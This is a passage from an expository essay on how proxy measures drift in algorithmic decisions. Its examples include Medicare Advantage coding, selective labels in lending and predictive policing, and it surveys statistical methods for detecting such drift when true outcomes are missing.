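People often change their behaviour once they know what a score depends on, and some of these changes are welcome. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) defines gaming as socially undesirable strategic behaviour that wins someone an unwarranted good outcome. This definition excludes people who become better qualified and people who avoid an unjustified decision against them.

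A healthy patient who orders unnecessary scans to get a call from the clinic is gaming the proxy. If C finally books the appointments that C has needed all year, C's bills rise towards those of an equally sick patient with good access, which corrects an error. Both responses are drift under the formal definition, because a given level of spending no longer indicates what it used to. Honest corrections can therefore make old weights wrong too, and the clinic can't tell the two kinds of response apart from the bills alone.

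In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover about 35 million Americans on Medicare. The government pays them more for people with higher risk scores, which depend partly on recorded diagnoses, so an insurer can earn more by recording more diagnoses. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that members' risk scores in 2024 were about 14 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The commission can't say how much of the difference comes from fraud and how much from fuller documentation of real illnesses.

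A new risk model, phased in from 2024 to 2026, was meant to reduce the difference, which MedPAC projects will fall to about 10 percent in 2026. The government also cuts all insurers' scores by 5.9 percent, the legal minimum, which leaves them about 4 percent too high at a cost of 22 billion dollars. Because the cut is uniform, it favours insurers that code more heavily. In 2024, 16 percent of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, while eight organisations had scores more than 20 percent above the traditional level. Plans that code heavily can afford more benefits and attract more members, and taxpayers and everyone who pays Medicare premiums share the cost.

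These estimates are disputed. *MedPAC - with a grain of salt* (Buck, 2026), a memo for a group that advocates for Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare that puts the coding difference at only 1.5 to 2 percent. *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) confirms that the agency's leaders published their own estimates. The advocacy group has an interest in a low figure, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

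MedPAC estimates that who joins accounts for more of the overpayment than coding does, at 57 billion of the 76 billion dollars in extra spending projected for 2026. People whose risk scores overpredict their costs enrol more often than people whose scores underpredict them. A given score therefore corresponds to lower costs inside the programme than outside it, even if every diagnosis is accurate and no insurer tries to attract such people.

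Officials can also manipulate scores on other people's behalf. Colombia used a proxy means test to decide who qualified for social programmes. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that after local officials received the formula, an unusually large number of households had scores just on the eligible side of the cutoff. This clustering was greater where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. In a case like this, the score drifts from households' actual means mostly near the cutoff, where it determines who gets help.

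### When decisions shape the data

Selective labels can make a model wrong about people whose records match those in its data. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Fifty have steady jobs and a 10 percent chance of default, and the other fifty have unsteady jobs and a 40 percent chance. The files don't mention jobs, but the loan officer asks about them and lends to everyone with a steady job and to ten of the others. On average, nine of these sixty borrowers default. A model trained on their files would therefore predict a 15 percent default rate for anyone with that score, although the rate across all 100 applicants would be 25 percent.

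A model trained on the records predicts a default rate of 15 percent for anyone with that score. If the bank then replaces the officer with the model and lends to all 100 applicants, 25 of them default. The applicants and the economy are the same as before, but the records covered only people the officer had approved, so the proxy stopped tracking default accurately when the bank stopped using the officer. In symbols, the bank needs Pr(T | P) but has data only on Pr(T | P, approved). The two are equal if approval depended only on the recorded score, or also on factors unrelated to default. Otherwise, without new evidence or assumptions, the bank can only put bounds on the true rate.

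Selective labels can also hide drift. If a bank stops lending to a group and the group's finances then improve, the bank gets no repayments that would reveal the improvement.

Policing decisions can increase the error in crime records. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. The police make 100 patrols a year, and each patrol records one crime wherever it goes. If they divide patrols in proportion to past records, the first district's share of all recorded crime stays at 60 percent. The original error never corrects itself, and the additional data makes it look better supported. If they send every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, its share rises to 80 percent after one year and 87 percent after two.

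Dividing each year's new records by the number of patrols would show that the districts are equal, but only if some patrols still go to both. In real cities, residents also report many crimes themselves, and those reports depend less on where the police are. The loop should therefore be strongest for offences that police mostly discover on patrol, such as drug crimes.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this in 2016 by running a predictive policing algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was about equally common in both groups. When they assumed that extra policing would turn up 20 percent more crimes in the places the algorithm chose, its predictions favoured those places more and more strongly. The simulation shows that the loop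 can arise from real records, but it does not measure how much the loop changed policing in Oakland.

### Drift without anyone optimising the proxy

Only over-optimisation and gaming require someone to push for a higher score. A new list of diagnoses, a pandemic or a free shuttle bus can make a proxy drift even when nobody is using it. The loan officer in the example wasn't trying to approve people with high credit scores, but selective labels still arose because any rule that refuses some applicants leaves gaps in the data. The policing loop does depend on police using the proxy, since they go where recorded crime is high, but they needn't want recorded crime to rise.

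Goodhart's law is therefore a poor general theory of drift. Keeping a formula secret might discourage gaming, but a secret poverty test would still go out of date as families moved house and prices changed. The causes of drift are also hard to separate. The kidney failure codes drifted partly because doctors kept better records and partly because better records brought in more money, and the hospitals' data can't show how much each contributed.

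## Can drift be detected when the true outcome is missing?

The clinic's shuttle bus raised spending without making anyone sicker, but the bills would have looked the same if patients' need had risen. To tell the difference, the clinic requires evidence of need other than the bills. It could assess a few patients properly, use earlier occasions when the true outcome was known, compare several imperfect outcomes, or make assumptions about the outcomes it can't see. Roughly, each option requires less data on true outcomes than the one before it, but also establishes less.

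### Auditing a small sample

The most direct method is to pick patients with the same score at random from each group and have a doctor assess how much care each one needs. If the score means the same thing in both groups, about the same share of each group should need a call.

Suppose the shares are 30 percent for patients with poor access to care and 20 percent for patients with good access. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error:

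z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, p is the share in the two groups combined, and n is the number of patients in each group. If there were no real gap, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5 percent of the time. With 200 patients per group, z is about 2.3, which is reasonable evidence of a gap. With 50 per group, z is about 1.2, so the clinic can't rule out chance.

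A small audit that finds no significant gap between the groups is weak evidence that no gap exists. If the true shares are 30 and 20 percent, an audit of 200 patients per group finds a significant gap 64 percent of the time, and an audit of 50 per group only 21 percent of the time. The clinic would need about 290 patients per group to find it 80 percent of the time, the conventional standard.

Detecting drift takes two audits, because one can reveal only a mismatch at a single date. If the share among patients with poor access rises from 20 to 30 percent between two audits of 200, z is again 2.3. It is harder to show that the gap between the groups has widened from 0 to 10 points. Even with 200 patients from each group at each date, or 800 assessments in total, z is only 1.7. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, note that labelling a single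 hospital discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes and often involves several experienced clinicians. At 10 minutes each, 800 summaries would take more than 130 hours.

The audit also assumes that the doctor's assessment is close to the target and that the randomly chosen patients actually get assessed. Patients like C, who miss appointments, are probably the most likely to drop out of the sample, and their spending is also the most misleading.

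### Stretching an audit with predictions

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few true outcomes with predictions for many other people. To estimate a group's average need, the clinic calculates

estimate = average prediction for the unaudited + average of (truth − prediction) for the audited

Suppose a model predicts an average need of 4 for 10,000 unaudited patients with poor access, and a doctor assesses another 100. If their true need averages 1.2 points more than the model predicted, the estimate for the group is 5.2. The model can be badly biased without biasing this estimate, because the audit measures the model's average error, which is then added to the average prediction. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method and proved that its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model.

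The audit alone would also give an unbiased estimate, so what the predictions add is precision. The variance of the combined estimate is

Var(prediction)/N + Var(truth − prediction)/n

for N unaudited and n audited patients. Suppose need has a variance of 4 and the model accounts for half of it. The audit alone has a variance of 4/100, or 0.04. With the predictions, the variance is 2/10,000 + 2/100, or about 0.02, so 100 assessments do the work of almost 200. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule of thumb. When unaudited records are plentiful, the number of true outcomes needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in the truth that the predictions account for.

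Even a crude proxy can help. Doctors assign the diagnosis code from the previous section to 80 percent of patients with the illness and 10 percent of those without it. Under Chen and colleagues' formulas, using that code as the prediction cuts the number of assessments by 43 percent if a fifth of patients have the illness, and by 31 percent if a tenth do.

Very bad predictions would make the basic version less precise than the audit alone, so *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the predictions by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of zero gives the same estimate as the audit alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased at any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased.

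The reduction in assessments is smallest for patients with the worst records. Suppose R² is 0.6 for patients with full files and 0.2 for patients with thin ones. To match the precision of 100 unaided assessments in each group, the clinic needs about 40 assessments of patients with full files and 80 of patients with thin ones. If it divided its assessments equally, its estimates would be less precise for patients with thin files, whom it already measured poorly.

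When the audit compares patients with equal scores, the score can't improve the estimate because those patients all have the same prediction. The clinic needs other facts about them. Gao and Gronsbell use the audited patients in each group to fit a model that predicts the missing outcomes from the score and whatever else is on file, then average its predictions over the unaudited patients. They prove that the estimates approach the right answer as the audit grows, even if this model has the wrong form. In two real audits, one of health records and one of medical images, the method cut the variance by about half.

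All of these methods assume that the audited patients are a random sample of the population in question, so last year's audit doesn't qualify. If the clinic measured its correction of 1.2 points before the shuttle bus started, the correction is now wrong, and adding thousands of unaudited patients only makes the wrong answer look more precise. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026) simulated this problem in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, drawing the audited and unaudited people from different populations. As the samples grew, the intervals from ordinary prediction-powered inference contained the true value less often.

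### What past experiments can show

Medical researchers have a version of this problem whenever a drug's effect on survival takes years to appear. They often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a valid surrogate. Once we know a patient's value of the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the true outcome. In symbols,

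Pr(T | P, treatment) = Pr(T | P)

The treatment must affect the true outcome only through the surrogate. This is the definition of a proxy that hasn't drifted, except that it compares treated and untreated patients instead of two dates.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, and by the 1980s many American doctors were prescribing drugs to suppress these beats. The trial took patients in whom one of these drugs had already suppressed the extra beats, and randomly assigned them to stay on it or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

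Extra heartbeats predicted death in untreated patients. The drugs reduced the extra heartbeats but harmed the heart in other ways, so having fewer of them no longer meant a lower risk of death. No amount of data on untreated patients would have revealed this, and neither would a trial that measured only heartbeats. An institution that acts to improve a proxy therefore can't rely on how well the proxy predicted outcomes beforehand.

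Prentice's criterion is hard to apply. Checking it requires a trial that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome, and a small trial can easily miss a real difference. A surrogate that passes for one drug might fail for the next if the new drug has side effects the old one lacked. Researchers have since tended to compare many trials to see how closely effects on the surrogate track effects on the true outcome.

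Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues, who work at Meta, do something similar for any setting with a history of comparisons. For each past experiment, site or period, they subtract the true result from the proxy's result. The average of these differences estimates the proxy's usual bias. Their variance, minus the part that sampling error explains, estimates how much the bias changes from one occasion to the next. The next time only the proxy is available, the 95 percent interval for the true result is

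(proxy result − usual bias) ± 1.96 × √(sampling variance + variance of the bias)

Suppose a group of clinics has tested 20 outreach programmes and knows each one's effect on both spending and assessed need. When the effects on spending were converted to points of need, they overstated the benefit by 0.3 points on average, and the variance of the bias was 0.16. For a new programme, the estimate based on spending is a benefit of 1 point, with a standard error of 0.2. Taken at face value, this gives an interval of 0.6 to 1.4, so the programme clearly works. Adjusting for the average bias and its variance gives an interval of about −0.2 to 1.6, so the programme might do nothing.

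The researchers tested the method on two real datasets. In one, a text classifier estimated how much toxic language appeared in readers' comments at 25 publications. In the other, Meta used a predicted long-term outcome to judge experiments early. The researchers hid the true results for one publication or experiment at a time and checked whether the interval from the proxy overlapped the interval from the true outcome.

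| | Intervals that overlap | Width relative to the true outcome's interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments, proxy only | 64% | 0.5 |
| Toxic comments, adjusted | 96% | 1.3 |
| Long-term experiments, proxy only | 68% | 1.2 |
| Long-term experiments, adjusted | 100% | 2.9 |

Overlap is a lenient test, since two intervals can overlap even if the proxy's interval misses the true value, and wide intervals overlap more easily. About a third of the unadjusted intervals still failed it, which is good evidence that taking a proxy at face value produces overconfidence. The method needs only the summary results of past experiments, which companies often keep after deleting individual records.

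The method allows for drift of the size seen in past cases, but it does not detect drift in the current case. The researchers accept that it can't correct for a change unlike any in those past cases. With only a few past cases, the estimate of usual drift is unreliable, though resampling them helps.

### Comparing imperfect outcomes with each other

Sometimes nobody has ever recorded the true outcome. For example, fraud depends on the claimant's intent, so Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used inaccuracies in claims as its outcome, which also counts honest mistakes. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test for such cases. The analyst lists one or more *permitted* outcomes, which are reasonable if imperfect proxies for the target, and one *impermissible* outcome that the model should not predict, such as race. The model passes if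 it predicts the permitted outcomes significantly better than the impermissible one.

The analyst first converts the model's scores into probabilities separately for each outcome, using data set aside for this step. The analyst then calculates a loss for each person and outcome, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. When there are several permitted outcomes, the analyst ranks the losses within each person and tests whether the impermissible outcome tends to have the largest loss. Passing this test is evidence that the model isn't mainly predicting the impermissible outcome, but failing it is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

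Coston tried the test on a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students will earn above-median first-year grades. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 46 percent of students and the best-predicted for only 2 percent. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent of students. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed.

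The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93 percent of the students in the data were white. After the conversion to probabilities, a model that gives everyone the same score would give each student a 93 percent chance of being white and a 50 percent chance of above-median grades. Its average loss would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so it would fail the test without containing any information about race. Coston converts the scores partly to remove the effect of how common each outcome is, but the effect remains.

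A measure that doesn't depend on how common each outcome is better supports the concern. Given one white and one non-white student, the model scored the white student higher 89 percent of the time. It ranked pairs of students correctly only 63 percent of the time for first-year grades, 65 percent for final grades and 76 percent for the bar exam. The model probably tracks race more closely than success, although the dataset is missing some records, particularly for non-white students.

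Coston also tested COMPAS, the court risk tool, with rearrest as the permitted outcome. The test did not show that COMPAS predicted rearrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25. The same problem could explain this, since only about a fifth of the defendants were that young. The comparison between rearrest and race narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025. COMPAS ranked pairs of defendants correctly 70 percent of the time for rearrest, 69 percent for being under 25 and 68 percent for race, so any advantage for rearrest is slight.

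Passing the test would not have shown that COMPAS predicts crime. A model could predict rearrest much better than race and still mostly be predicting where the police patrol. The test can't find an error that all the permitted outcomes share, and such errors are common. The clinic's bills, prescriptions and recorded diagnoses would all miss the needs of patients who can't get appointments. The clinic could repeat the test each year and treat a new failure as a warning, but if access to care got worse, all three measures might drift together without causing a failure.

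### Choosing between labels with a thousand records

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels before anyone trains the final model. It uses an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct records. For each group and label, AEquity measures how quickly the reconstruction improves as the network trains on more examples, and uses this to estimate roughly how many examples the group requires. If Black and white patients with the same label require very different numbers, the label may apply to different kinds of patient in the two groups.

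The researchers applied AEquity to the well-known case of predicting cost in place of illness, using 1,024 patients, or 3 percent of the available data. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the two racial groups differed by 0.47 on AEquity's logarithmic scale (95 percent interval 0.36 to 0.52), which means one group required about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. This result agrees with earlier research, which had already found the chronic-conditions label to be better.

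That is encouraging for such a small sample, but a difference between groups needn't mean that a label is wrong. If Black and white patients with the greatest need tend to have different illnesses, even a perfect label would pick out different kinds of patient in each group. In another test, on a national health survey, the difference between the groups was 1.0 for death within one year and 0.6 for death within five. Gulamali and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer the five-year label. But death records are presumably about as accurate over one year as over five, so something besides errors in the label must be affecting the result. A label that misses the same illnesses in both groups could also make them look alike, which would hide the error. AEquity is therefore better for identifying labels that need checking than for deciding whether they are wrong.

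### Monitoring a lender's loans over time

Banks usually observe an outcome eventually, at least for the loans they make. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol with five layers. The researchers trained models on 134,804 loans that the American online lender LendingClub made in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 of its loans from 2016. The recorded default rate rose from 15.6 to 23.3 percent. The researchers set their thresholds and rules for interpreting the results in advance, which made it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterwards.

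| Layer | What the researchers did | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | Scored the 2016 loans with models trained on 2013 loans | Ranking was as good as before, but the probabilities were wrong |
| Oracle gap | Compared those models with new ones trained on 2016 loans | The new models ranked pairs correctly only 0.8 to 1.6 points more often |
| Calibration | Shifted all predictions to match the 2016 default rate | The typical error in the probabilities fell from 7–8 points to 0.5–3 |
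| Input stability | Compared how each input related to default in the two years | Numerical inputs changed 2.5 times as much as they would by chance, which the rules classed as moderate |
| Planted drift | Changed some of the 2016 outcomes by a known rule | Only the largest change was clearly visible, and only with one of three types of model |

The ranking of applicants stayed the same, but banks also use the predicted probabilities to set interest rates. Adjusting for the higher default rate raises a predicted risk of 10 percent to about 15 percent, and a risk of 30 percent to about 41 percent. A bank that watched only the ranking would have missed this change, and if it kept the old figures, it would have undercharged nearly all applicants.

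The planted drift is the most useful layer because it shows what the protocol would have missed. The researchers changed 1.5, 4.6 or 9.2 percent of the outcomes, and the two smaller changes did not stand out. Even at 9.2 percent, only the random forests (models that average many decision trees) cleared the threshold in every run. So although the study found no large change in how the inputs relate to default, a change affecting one loan in twenty could have gone undetected. The models also ranked pairs correctly only 61 to 66 percent of the time to begin with, and it is hard to detect a slight weakening in a relationship that is already weak.

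The rise in defaults might not be real. The dataset excludes loans that borrowers were still repaying, and a default can end a loan early. Suppose that 16 of every 100 loans default in both years, but a third of the good loans from 2016 are still open when the data are collected. Only 56 of the 84 good loans are on file, so the recorded default rate is 16 out of 72, or 22 percent. Shoeibi and colleagues could not check this because the data include neither the length of each loan nor the date of collection.

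All five layers use outcomes from the later period, so the protocol can't give a warning until those loans have had time to default. It also treats recorded default as the true outcome. Applied to arrests or billing codes, it would show whether a model still predicted the records, but not whether the records still meant the same thing. Conversely, Boston hospitals' more generous coding of kidney failure would have looked like a change in patients' risk, when much of the change was in how cases were labelled.

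Monitoring only the inputs would give an earlier warning and require no outcome data. At the clinic, though, it would show that spending had risen but not whether patients were sicker.

### Bounds on outcomes nobody saw

In the earlier loan example, a loan officer approved 60 of 100 applicants with the same credit score, and nine of those 60 defaulted. The default rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 9 percent, if none of the other 40 would have defaulted, to 49 percent, if all of them would have. Without an assumption about how the officer chose, the records can't narrow this range, which includes the example's true rate of 25 percent.

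The bounds are widest for the group that the bank refuses most often. Suppose it approves 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, and 10 percent of the borrowers in each group default. The default rate for all applicants is then between 8 and 28 percent in the first group and between 4 and 64 percent in the second.

With bounds this wide, almost no drift is provable. Suppose that 15 of the 60 borrowers default the next year, up from nine. The new bounds are 15 and 55 percent, a range that overlaps heavily with the old one. A rise in risk across all 100 applicants would be provable only if at least 50 of the 60 borrowers defaulted.

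Assumptions can narrow the range. If the bank assumes that refused applicants are between one and three times as risky as borrowers, the range narrows to between 15 and 27 percent. A common stronger assumption is that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that the officer's choice carries no information about default beyond what is in the file. In this example, that assumption produces the mistaken figure of 15 percent again.

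Two models can sometimes be compared even when the bounds on each one's accuracy are wide. If they disagree only about applicants who received loans, the refused applicants affect both models' accuracy equally, and the recorded outcomes are enough to show which is more accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, generalize this idea. They test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current algorithm one of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal selection rates. If none would, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and keeps selection rates at least as equal, whatever the missing outcomes are. They have not yet applied the method to real data, but workers who bring disparate impact claims could use such an alternative as evidence.

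The most reliable way to narrow the bounds is to make some loans that the bank would normally refuse. If it lent to 50 refused applicants chosen at random, about 20 would default in this example. The bank could then estimate the default rate for all applicants to within about 5 percentage points. This is again an audited sample, and the bank would lose money on the loans that default.

### When auditors have to guess race

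Most of these checks compare groups, so the auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to. American lenders generally can't ask applicants about race except for mortgages, and regulators have often guessed it from surnames and addresses. In 2013 they used such guesses in a case against Ally Bank, which had to pay 80 million dollars to car buyers. Critics in Congress called the method junk science. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested how guessing race affects an audit, using about 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose self-reported race is on public record.

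The usual formula combines how common a surname is in each racial group with where members of each group live. The version in this study also used first names and assigned each voter to the most likely group. Of the people it labelled Black, 74 percent were Black and 22 percent were white. Of those it labelled white, 86 percent were white and 11 percent were Black.

These errors mix the groups. In the audit with true rates of 30 and 20 percent, mixing the groups in similar proportions would give measured rates of about 28 and 21 percent. With 200 people per group, z falls from 2.3 to about 1.6, so an auditor who guessed race would probably miss the gap. Raising z back to 2.3 would take about 440 people per group.

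Guessing race can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were 2.66 dollars a month higher than white voters'. Blending alone would have reduced the gap to 1.71 dollars, but the full analysis with guessed race gave 3.42 dollars. The formula relies on addresses, so it tends to assign people to the most common group where they live. A white person in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labelled Black, and premiums there also tend to be higher. Guessed race therefore partly reflects neighbourhood, which helps set the premium.

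After adjustment for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, guessed race still exaggerated the gap, which was 2.27 dollars by guessed race and 1.74 by self-reported race. For Asian voters, guessing reduced the unadjusted gap from 2.04 to 1.77 dollars, so an auditor can't assume that guessed race always errs in the same direction. The exaggeration may be unusually large in this dataset, because premiums vary only by postcode, age and sex. It might be smaller for a lender that priced loans mainly on individual credit histories.

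Guessed race is a proxy too, and it can drift. If Black families move into mostly white suburbs, the formula will label more of them white, and the measured gap will change even if no insurer changes a price. Collecting self-reported race for a random sample would reveal the formula's errors. Xin and colleagues also suggest that trusted third parties could hold the data, so that insurers never see it.

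The methods differ in the data they need and in what they can miss.

| Method | Data needed | Blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audited sample | True outcomes for a few hundred randomly chosen people in each group | Changes between audits, and people who never get assessed |
| Audit combined with predictions | Fewer true outcomes, plus predictions for many other people | Any difference between the audited people and the rest |
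| Past experiments | Proxy and true results from many earlier cases | A change unlike any in the past |
| Permitted and impermissible outcomes | At least one acceptable outcome, and the trait the model should not predict | Errors that all the acceptable outcomes share |
| AEquity | About a thousand records with several candidate labels | Labels that are wrong in the same way for both groups |
| Monitoring over time | Recorded outcomes from both periods | Drift in the recorded outcome itself, and small changes |
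| Bounds | Outcomes for the people selected, and the number refused | Nearly all drift, unless further assumptions narrow the range |
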